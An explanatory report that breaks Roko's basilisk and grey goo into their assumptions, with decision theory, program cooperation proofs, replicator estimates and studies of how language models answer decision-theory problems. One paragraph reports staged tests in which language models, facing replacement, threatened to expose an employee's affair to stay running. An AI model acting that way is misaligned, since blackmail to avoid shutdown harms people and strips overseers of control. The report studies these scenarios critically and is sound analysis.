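# Roko's basilisk and grey goo: what two AI-risk scenarios assume and how much of it is established science

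## The two scenarios and the assumptions they need

Roko's basilisk and grey goo are two hypothetical disasters that people often bring up when they discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 in which a powerful future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did too little to bring it about. Grey goo dates from 1986, when the American engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that copy themselves out of whatever they find, including living things, until nothing living remains. Drexler was warning about accidents, but later writers suggested that a hostile AI might invent such machines as a weapon.

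Each scenario depends on several claims that can be checked one at a time, although nobody can test the whole scenario by waiting to see whether it comes true. Some of the claims belong to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and others to physics, chemistry or biology. Some have much stronger evidence than others. Bacteria show that some things can copy themselves, but there is no comparable evidence that an AI could recreate a dead person well enough to punish them.

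### The basilisk, as Roko put it

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. On 23 July 2010, a regular contributor writing as Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" there. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know it from quotations. The main sources for these are the Alignment Forum's entry on the affair, which is sympathetic to LessWrong, and RationalWiki's unsympathetic article *Roko's basilisk*. Their quotations of the central passage match word for word where they overlap.

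Roko was writing about people who give money to reduce existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently ruins its future. He supposed a "positive singularity", in which machine intelligence grows explosively and things turn out well. He wrote that the AI in charge afterwards "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act, even though it may no longer be worth doing when the time comes. The punishment would be meant to make people who expect it give more out of fear, which would make the good outcome more likely.

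Roko imagined a future of plenty for everyone who had ignored the subject and "a living hell" for perhaps the least generous half of those who had tried to help. He admitted that this was unjust and thought it a very utilitarian kind of injustice. The trick in his title was a way to escape punishment. A person buys a lottery ticket, firmly resolved to donate the winnings, and on the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, some version of that person wins and donates the money. Roko also thought that the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they could best foresee its policy. Since merely hearing the argument supposedly puts a person in danger, another LessWrong user named the idea in 2011 after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

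Oddly, this AI is benevolent. It is a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) had proposed its goal. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters Fred wants box B. In another example, Fred hates a man named Steve and wants to kill him. Yudkowsky leaves this wish out of Fred's volition because Fred would be horrified by it if his hatred faded. An AI that pursued CEV would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where the results strongly agree. Roko had to assume that these extrapolated wishes could still include tormenting half-hearted donors.

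He also had to assume that the AI reasons like a utilitarian, judging acts by the total welfare they produce. When outcomes are uncertain, utilitarians usually compare acts by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-500 chance of losing $100,000, with nothing lost otherwise, has an expected value of minus $200. Roko later gave one in 500 as the rough probability that he had harmed himself by learning these ideas. If the harm is bad enough, even a small probability gives a large expected loss, so the basilisk can trouble someone who thinks it very unlikely. RationalWiki's reconstruction of the AI's calculation starts from the more than 150,000 people who die every day. If a benevolent AI could prevent those deaths, the benefit of arriving a little sooner might outweigh a great deal of cruelty to a few donors.

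Roko argued that a utilitarian AI pursuing CEV might torture donors, and that people should therefore never build one. Popular retellings reverse this into a demand to help build the AI or suffer. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side, and that designers should replace CEV with a goal that rules out punishing people who work to reduce existential risk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, which records the exchange, attributes the misreading to confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". A person may assert the first because Q is intolerable. RationalWiki's comparison with Pascal's wager, the old argument for believing in God because the stakes are so high, fits the retellings better than Roko's post.

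For judging the scenario the difference matters less than one might expect, because the warning and the demand both need the threat to be real. Suppose that somebody does build a superintelligence with this goal. Four more things must then hold:

1. A later agent's policy can sway an earlier person. The AI does not exist yet and can send nothing back in time, so the person has to predict what it would do and act on the prediction. A threat meant to work only in this way, with no causal contact between the parties, is an acausal threat.
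2. The AI would carry out the threat. By then the donors have either given or not given, and punishing them uses up resources.
3. The punishment can reach its target. Some donors might still be alive. For the rest, the AI would have to simulate a person from the past, and the fate of the simulation would have to matter to the person it copies.
4. Enough hearers would comply. If the threat moves nobody to give more, the AI gains nothing from having such a policy.

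### Grey goo, as Drexler put it

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* discusses grey goo in only two paragraphs and a footnote, by the count in Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*. The phrase spread mostly through the popular press. The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) quotes the main passage in full in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, an early quantitative study of the danger. In that passage, Drexler first described artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of his day, that could crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. He then described tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that could outcompete real bacteria, blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He warned that they could easily prove too tough, small and quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

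The machines need not be grey or gooey. Drexler explained the name as a reminder that machines able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Freitas prefers the term global ecophagy, roughly "eating the world's ecology". The machines would consume living things for their carbon, since designers usually imagine such machines as mostly carbon. By Freitas's figures, carbon makes up about 23% of the human body by weight but about 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter would also supply energy.

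Grey goo would spread quickly because the number of replicators would keep doubling. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined a replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. He estimated that its parts would contain under 150 million atoms, rounded this up to a billion to be safe, and assumed it could place a million atoms per second. It would then copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as quickly as a fast bacterium. After ten hours, or thirty-six doublings, one machine would have become more than 68 billion. This calculation assumes that suitable chemicals never run short, which is harder to ensure in the open environment than in a bottle.

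These machines would be extremely small. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A human hair is very roughly 80,000 nanometres thick, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. Freitas estimated that a self-copying machine would need at least about 70 million atoms. It would then have roughly the same mass as the smallest cells able to live on their own, which may be only 140 nanometres across.

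Covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons, hold the carbon atoms in a diamond together. Breaking one takes a lot of energy. Much weaker attractions hold water molecules together, so a puddle dries up at room temperature while a diamond stays as it is.

Living cells rely heavily on molecules that assemble themselves. The proteins of a virus shell, for example, drift about in the cell, jostled by heat, and stick together when matching surfaces happen to meet. Drexler's machines would work more like a robot arm in a factory, gripping a reactive fragment and holding it at a chosen spot while a covalent bond forms there. Making or breaking bonds in this way is called mechanosynthesis, and a molecular assembler is a hypothetical machine that uses it to build products, possibly including copies of itself. The appeal of an assembler is its generality, since the same atoms, as Drexler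 writes in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), a later edition of the book, make up soil, air and water in one arrangement and ripe strawberries in another. Cells are only partial evidence that an assembler could work. They show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but because they build themselves from self-assembling parts, they don't test whether a machine could do so by mechanosynthesis.

The scenario needs these four links:

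1. Machines can copy themselves from raw materials, with no outside factory to supply the difficult parts.
2. It is possible to build such machines atom by atom, at about the size of a bacterium.
3. They can spread in the open, where they must find their own food and energy and survive weather, competitors and human countermeasures.
4. An accident, a human or an AI would bring them into being. Drexler stressed accidents in 1986, though by 2004 he had come to regard runaway replication as a myth, as University of Toronto Magazine reported.

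### How strong a chain can be

This report uses four terms for how well a link is supported. A claim is demonstrated if someone has observed the thing or built it, such as the claim that bread dough rises. It is derived if it follows from accepted theory under stated premises. For example, astronomers can calculate the path of the solar eclipse of September 2090 from the motions of the Earth and the Moon. A claim is open if nothing rules it out but nobody has shown it, such as that someone now alive will reach the age of 130. It is conjectural if it has no worked-out support, such as the guess that people in the year 3000 will have given up money.

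The grades do not measure how likely a claim is. An open claim may be quite likely or very unlikely, and a derived claim is only as reliable as its premises.

Each scenario requires all of its assumptions to be true, so it cannot be more probable than its least probable assumption. This is because the cases in which A and B are both true are a subset of the cases in which A is true, and also of those in which B is true, so P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A) or P(B). For example, if a scenario needs four assumptions with invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, its probability is at most 0.05, and raising the 0.9 to 1 does not change that limit. For the same reason, the fact that bacteria copy themselves does little to make the whole grey goo scenario probable.

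It is tempting to go further and multiply, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.018. This is correct only if the links are independent, meaning that learning that some of them hold leaves the probability of the others unchanged. The general rule is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C),

and the conditional probabilities can be very different from the plain ones when links share a cause. Suppose that it snows on 10% of mornings. A bus and a train are each late on 90% of snowy mornings and on 2% of the others, and once the weather is fixed neither affects the other. Each is then late on about 11% of all mornings. Multiplying those two figures suggests that both are late on about 1.2% of mornings, but the true figure is about 8.1%, nearly seven times as high, because snow delays them together.

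Both scenarios contain links of this kind. An AI that was exceptionally good at engineering would make it easier to build machines atom by atom and could also be the builder, so the second and fourth links of grey goo become more probable together. Roko pointed out a similar connection in his own scenario: the more readily a donor gives in to the imagined threat, the more reason the AI has to punish. Multiplying the probabilities of the links as if they were independent would therefore make both scenarios look less probable than they are. Even so, neither scenario can be more probable than its least probable link.

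The fourth link of grey goo can come about in alternative ways, and adding an alternative can raise the probability, whereas adding a link can lower it. If an accident has a probability of 0.01, a human maker 0.02 and an AI 0.05 (invented numbers again), the probability that at least one of them occurs is between 0.05 and 0.08. A proof that accidents are impossible would lower the upper figure to 0.07 and leave the lower one unchanged.

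## How a future agent's choice could matter to a decision made now

Roko's scenario first assumes that a future AI's policy can influence a person today who predicts it. In a mild, everyday example, a shop orders umbrellas in August because its manager expects customers to want them in October. The manager bases this forecast on last year's sales, not on any one customer's future choice, so nobody concludes that a customer should buy an umbrella in October so that the shop will have ordered it in August. Decision theorists disagree about whether the customer should reason this way if the manager could predict each customer almost perfectly, and the basilisk takes its logic from that dispute.

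### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard version of the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A player faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or take only box B, which philosophers call one-boxing. Before the player chooses, a predictor with a good record has guessed what the player will do and put the million in box B only if she expected the player to one-box. The player's choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

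Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the player makes. A player who takes only box B should then expect to find the million with probability p. A player who takes both should expect to find it with probability 1 − p, since the million is there only if the predictor made a mistake. The expected winnings are

one box: p × 1,000,000

two boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

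One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × p is greater than 1,001,000, or p is greater than 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give her an accuracy of 99%. By this calculation, one-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that one has left box A behind is good news because it means box B is probably full.

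Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal effects, which here is taking both boxes. Let q be the probability that box B is already full. The player's choice cannot change q, because the predictor has left. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is.

Neither calculation contains an error. EDT lets the probability that the box is full vary with the choice, because the choice is evidence about what the box contains, while CDT holds that probability fixed. The result is awkward for CDT because people who follow it usually get only $1,000, since a good predictor foresees their choice and leaves the box empty.

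### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The same disagreement arises when two similar players face the prisoner's dilemma, in which each separately chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

An agent that follows CDT defects, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. It pays $15 instead of $10 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Two followers of CDT therefore end up with $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

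Now suppose that the other player is a near-copy who makes the same move with probability r. On the evidential reckoning,

cooperating is worth 10 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 10r

defecting is worth 1 × r + 15 × (1 − r) = 15 − 14r

Cooperating pays more on average when 24r is greater than 15, or r is greater than 0.625. Against a copy that makes the same choice nine times in ten, cooperating pays an average of $9 and defecting $2.40. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem, with each player's move serving as a prediction of the other's.

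The calculation works only if r, the chance of a match, holds for each of the two moves. Two agents can agree very often without either one's choice being evidence of the other's. Suppose 95% of a population defects, each person for their own reasons. Two strangers from it will make the same move about 90% of the time, because both usually defect. But a stranger who cooperates will still meet a cooperator only 5% of the time, so her choice is no evidence of what the other player will do. This distinction will matter when one of the agents is an AI that nobody has built.

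### Choosing the output of a decision procedure

EDT does well in Newcomb's problem, but it has an embarrassment of its own. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion in some people's arteries makes them love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer. In this imaginary world, smoking itself is harmless. EDT, at least in its simplest form, refuses to smoke, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. This looks silly, since refusing does nothing to remove the lesion. (Some defenders of EDT reply that a person who already notices the craving learns nothing more from the act of smoking.)

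Logical decision theories try to get both cases right. In these theories an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, or wherever something models it accurately. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in their paper, is the most developed of them. Like CDT and EDT, it tells an agent to pick the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

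EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome, supposing *a*) × U(outcome),

where U measures how much the agent values an outcome. The three theories differ over what "supposing *a*" means. EDT treats *a* as a piece of news and updates every probability in the light of it. CDT imagines reaching into the world and setting the act to *a*, and then changes only what the act would cause. FDT imagines that the agent's decision procedure has *a* as its output, and changes everything that depends on that output.

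Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to explain what they call subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads the answer on one can be fairly sure of the other's, because both compute the same function. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. A good predictor in Newcomb's problem has an accurate model of the player's reasoning, which acts something like a second calculator, so an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent smokes.

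FDT also differs from both older theories in a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT has nothing to gain by paying, and a follower of EDT would see paying only as bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both behind. A follower of FDT would pay on arrival, so they can promise honestly and get the lift.

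| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | box B alone | box B alone |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |

The family includes two earlier theories. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the agent considers what would follow from each possible output of the computation it is running, given everything it has observed so far. In the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent ranks whole policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. It judges them from the standpoint it had before it observed anything.

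Timeless and updateless agents choose differently in a game based on a coin toss. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she gives the player $10,000, but only if she predicts that the player would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100. A timeless agent keeps its money because it can no longer win the $10,000. An updateless agent compares the policies by their expected value before the toss. Paying on tails was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing, so it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also ranks policies. An AI that reasoned like this could stick to a policy even when doing so left it worse off. The next step in the argument is whether it would stick to a policy of punishment.

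### Programs that can read each other

Most of the argument so far rests on intuitions about strange cases, but mathematicians have proved that cooperation is possible in one setting. In that setting, each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that can read the other program's source code before it moves.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for such games. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, defines it as a pair of programs where either player would lower their own expected payoff by replacing their program. The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, and each player gets $10. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and that player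 gets at most $1. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable, although defecting is the better move in the ordinary game.

This kind of cooperation is fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the first copy behaves. If the programs simulate each other instead of comparing code, each ends up simulating a simulation of itself, and neither ever finishes.

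Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a better method. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent at first sight. In fact they always cooperate, given enough power to search for proofs. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, goes as follows:

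1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, and P would be true. Anyone can see this from the two programs, and the formal system in which they search can prove it too. So the system proves "if P is provable, then P".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any consistent or inconsistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Whenever such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P itself.
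4. The system therefore proves P. Both FairBots find the proof, and both cooperate.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that the formal system proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument for calling a pair of FairBots an equilibrium. A player who replaces one FairBot with a program that defects gets defection in return.

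FairBots can cooperate even if different people write them in different programming languages. But they also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so pass up $15. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which requires a second proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates. Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot limited to proofs below a certain length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is high enough.

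These results don't depend on rejecting CDT. A player who submits a program causes the opponent's program to read it and respond, so even a follower of CDT has good reason to submit FairBot. The theorems are therefore more secure than the arguments about Newcomb's problem, but they apply to the basilisk only to a limited extent, because in Roko's scenario there is no code for anyone to read.

### Objections to functional decision theory

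Functional decision theory (FDT) asks what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different output on the same input. That is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling something other than 7336, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason from impossible suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory (CDT). They regard it as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason well about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false.

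Many philosophers deny that winning money in Newcomb's problem is a sign of rationality. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, argued in 1999 that the predictor has set things up to reward irrational people. One can also invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would start choosing alphabetically as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

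The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that following FDT can make people miserable with no benefit to them. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would ruin his life. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the right choice under FDT were not to have children, the father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. Since he would rather exist unhappily than not at all, under FDT he should have children. But he already exists, and he would be better off without them.

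The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint in 2019, using an example in which a person must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb, which the person can see, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box. She would have left the left box empty if she had expected the person to take it. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb in it.

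Defenders of FDT accept this consequence. The predictor almost never makes such a mistake, so nearly everyone with that disposition saves $100 and comes to no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares had already argued similarly about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when the player can see that both boxes are full. They argue that people who would take both boxes mostly find box B empty. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, reports simulations in which FDT performs well in direct competition with the other theories. This supports the claim that agents with FDT's dispositions do better, but Schwarz and MacAskill can accept this. They object that someone looking at a bomb already knows which case she is in, and they think a theory of rational choice should give her good advice there.

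MacAskill's other objection matters more for the basilisk. FDT assumes there is a fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. We could say that it does different sums or that it does the same sums in a different notation, and nothing about how it physically works determines which description is right. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent should identify such dependencies. The difficulty is small for two copies of one program and much greater for a human brain and a machine of unknown design.

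In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of professional philosophers described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one, and another 31% gave some other answer. These figures, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, are based on 1,071 people, because 714 others skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists in the survey, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis. Most of these specialists therefore favour the answer that CDT gives, and an agent that follows CDT sees no point in punishing people for choices they have already made. However, a survey of philosophers is poor evidence about what decision theory a future AI would use.

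### How language models answer

An informal test from early 2026, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, gave Newcomb's problem to seven large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and all seven chose one box. The models that also answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke. Together, these choices fit FDT better than they fit CDT or the simplest form of EDT.

The test also reduced the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. Under evidential decision theory, one-boxing then has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok did the same calculation and still chose one box, which suggests that it was not choosing by expected value. Each model answered only a few times, and the test's wording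 may have influenced the answers. The models' training text also probably included these puzzles and other people's solutions to them.

DTBench, a more systematic test from Redwood Research, has 537 questions on Newcomb-like problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as those asking what a given theory recommends, and 130 test which theory a model favours. Answers to the second kind can mislead. One such question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. "No" counts as a CDT answer, but Emery Cooper noted when discussing the results for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 that a model might give it for reasons unrelated to preferring CDT.

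In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose moves in a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar its opponent was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and fell to zero at 100% similarity.

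In their written reasoning, the models often treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same move, which is the role of r in the calculation above. Yet many models largely ignored whether the score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from random dice rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed, but not what it was.

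Present-day AI systems can produce the kind of reasoning that Roko's scenario requires of its AI, and some of them act on it in simple games. This makes it a little easier to believe that a superintelligence might reason that way, although a different training method could lead to different reasoning. These systems' answers don't establish which decision theory is correct. They are also evidence only about the AI in Roko's scenario, not about the human who has to predict it.

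### A person today and an unbuilt AI

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts first and the player chooses later. Roko's scenario has the same order, with a donor living today in the predictor's position and the future AI in the player's. The donor gives money if she expects the AI to punish people who don't, just as the predictor fills box B if it expects the player to take only that box. The AI's policy can influence the donor only if her expectation depends on what the policy actually is.

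Let *a* be the probability that a person deciding now expects punishment if the AI would in fact punish, and *b* the probability that she expects it if the AI would not. The difference, *a* − *b*, measures how much the AI's policy influences her expectation. For a Newcomb predictor who is 99% accurate, this difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. At the break-even accuracy of 0.5005, it is only 0.001. The strongest point in the basilisk's favour at this stage of the argument is that a very weak dependence can make a policy worthwhile when the stakes are large enough.

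But the difference may well be zero. If a reader has, say, a 30% chance of believing Roko's argument, that chance is the same whether or not the eventual AI would punish anyone, because she is reacting to the argument, and Roko had no AI to examine when he wrote it. If she turns out to be right about the AI, that is a coincidence, like the two calculators both being pink.

A believer in the basilisk could reply that reasoning alone connects her to the AI. People can already predict that a working calculator nobody has built yet will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. If it followed from logic alone that every benevolent superintelligence would punish half-hearted donors, a careful person could work that out today, and her conclusion would depend on the same logic as the AI's. However, nobody has shown that this follows. The AI's decision would depend on its design, its goals and many facts that she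 doesn't know, so her rough sketch of its reasoning is far from a copy of the calculation.

Cooperation between programs that can read each other's code follows from accepted mathematics. Roko's argument needs a similar dependence between a person today and an AI that hasn't been built, but those two can't read each other's code, and no other premise has been found that would establish the dependence. It is still an open question whether somebody could predict a future AI's policy well enough for that policy to matter. No known result rules this out, but nobody has shown how to do it.

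## Whether the AI would carry out the threat

Even if a person today could predict a future AI's policy, Roko's scenario also assumes that the AI would choose to punish people. The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources and could not make it arrive any sooner.

People carry out threats partly so that their later threats will be believed. A parent who has said there will be no pudding until the bedroom is tidy may prefer to give in, but the child would then take the next threat less seriously. The AI comes into existence only once, so it never needs to make this threat again. If it wanted a reputation for ruthlessness for some other purpose, it could get one by punishing people for things they do after it exists.

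Causal decision theory (CDT) supports the objection, because an agent that follows it considers only what its act will cause. Such an agent can still gain by binding itself in advance. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver sees this and has to swerve. The AI cannot bind itself until it exists, and by then the people it wants to influence have already decided.

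Language models have attempted blackmail, but only of the ordinary, causal kind. In staged tests that Anthropic began publishing in 2025, models working as office assistants learned from a company's emails that an employee was about to replace them and was having an affair. Some threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept them running. He could read the threat before he acted, and the model stood to gain if he gave in. Roko's AI cannot send its victims a message, so these tests are weak evidence about whether it would punish them.

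### Alice and Bob

An example with two agents, Alice and Bob, shows how Roko answers the objection. Alice is alive now. Bob is a program that nobody has run yet, but Alice has his source code and is certain that somebody will run it one day. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice reads the code and concludes that she should leave the money. Bob has therefore influenced her before he exists, without anything travelling back in time.

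Now suppose Bob's code contains a decision theory instead of a fixed rule, so that he chooses whether to punish. If he follows CDT, he will see that Alice's decision is in the past and leave her alone. Alice can tell this from his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he chooses as if he were setting the output of his decision procedure everywhere it runs. That includes Alice's head, where it ran when she worked out what he would do. She paid if the output was to punish her for refusing, and kept her money if it was to leave her alone. Bob therefore adopts the policy of punishing, and expects never to have to act on it.

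Alice is in a very unusual position, since she has Bob's exact code, can work out what it does and is sure he will exist. This knowledge makes her vulnerable. If she had never read the code, Bob's policy could not have affected her decision, and he would have had no reason to punish her. Bob also has to know that Alice would give in if she found out he was going to punish her. If she would refuse anyway, his policy only wastes his resources.

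### When punishing would pay

The following simple model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. An AI gains *g* if a particular person helps to create it, and it pays a cost *c* if it punishes her. She helps with probability *q1* if the AI's policy is to punish people who don't help, and with probability *q0* if its policy is to leave them alone. The AI's expected gains are

punishing: *q1* × *g* − (1 − *q1*) × *c*

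not punishing: *q0* × *g*

Punishing is the better policy when

(*q1* − *q0*) × *g* > (1 − *q1*) × *c*

The left side is the value of the extra help the threat produces, and the right side is the expected loss from punishing people who refuse despite the threat.

Let *g* be 100, *c* be 1 and *q0* be 0, so that nobody helps without the threat. Punishing is then worthwhile if 100 × *q1* is greater than 1 − *q1*, which means that more than 1 in 101 people, or about 1%, must give in to the threat. A superintelligence might need even fewer resources to punish people. If *c* were 0.01, about one person in ten thousand would be enough. The objection that punishment wastes resources is therefore weaker than it looks, at least if the AI follows a logical decision theory.

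What matters far more is whether *q1* differs from *q0* at all when people cannot inspect the AI's policy. If the two are equal, the threat brings in no extra help, and punishing loses however cheap it is. The difference depends on two things. One is *a* − *b* from the discussion of Newcomb's problem, which measures how much a person's expectation of punishment depends on what the AI would really do. The other is how much that expectation changes her behaviour. If she helps with probability *h1* when she expects punishment and *h0* when she doesn't, then

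*q1* − *q0* = (*a* − *b*) × (*h1* − *h0*)

Suppose that 30% of people expect punishment whatever the AI's real policy is, that half of these people help out of fear, and that nobody else helps. Then 15% of people help under either policy, so *q1* and *q0* are both 0.15. With the original values of *g* and *c*, the AI gains an average of 15 per person if it leaves everyone alone and 14.15 if it punishes those who refused.

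A slight connection between the AI's policy and people's expectations could change the answer. If 31% expected punishment from an AI that would punish and 30% from one that would not, punishing would gain 14.66 per person when *c* is 1, compared with 15 for not punishing. When *c* is 0.1, punishing would gain 15.42. A weak connection can therefore be enough to favor punishing when *c* is small, but some connection is still necessary.

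### Yudkowsky's two obstacles

Yudkowsky replied at length to Roko's argument in a 2014 Reddit thread. He first objected that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people. He did not think this objection decisive, because it relies on causal decision theory (CDT), and he saw that challenges to CDT, including his own timeless decision theory, could also weaken the objection. He then described two more obstacles.

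One objection is that people know too little about the future AI. In timeless decision theory, two players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if each knows certain things about the other. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough about a future AI to become a target for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

Later work on decision theory makes this obstacle look larger. Wei Dai points out in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that his updateless decision theory (UDT) assumes an agent can read its own source code. Such an agent could treat the link between its decisions and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans cannot read their own code, and he doesn't know how they should reason about such links. So a person who somehow obtained the AI's code would still need her own to analyze the link this way.

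Functional decision theory (FDT) has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such links from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

Yudkowsky's other obstacle is that the AI would rather bluff. It does best if people believe that it will punish them and it then doesn't bother. With the original numbers, its gains are:

| The AI's policy | The person helps | The person refuses |
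|---|---|---|
| Punish those who refuse | 100 | −1 |
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 0 |

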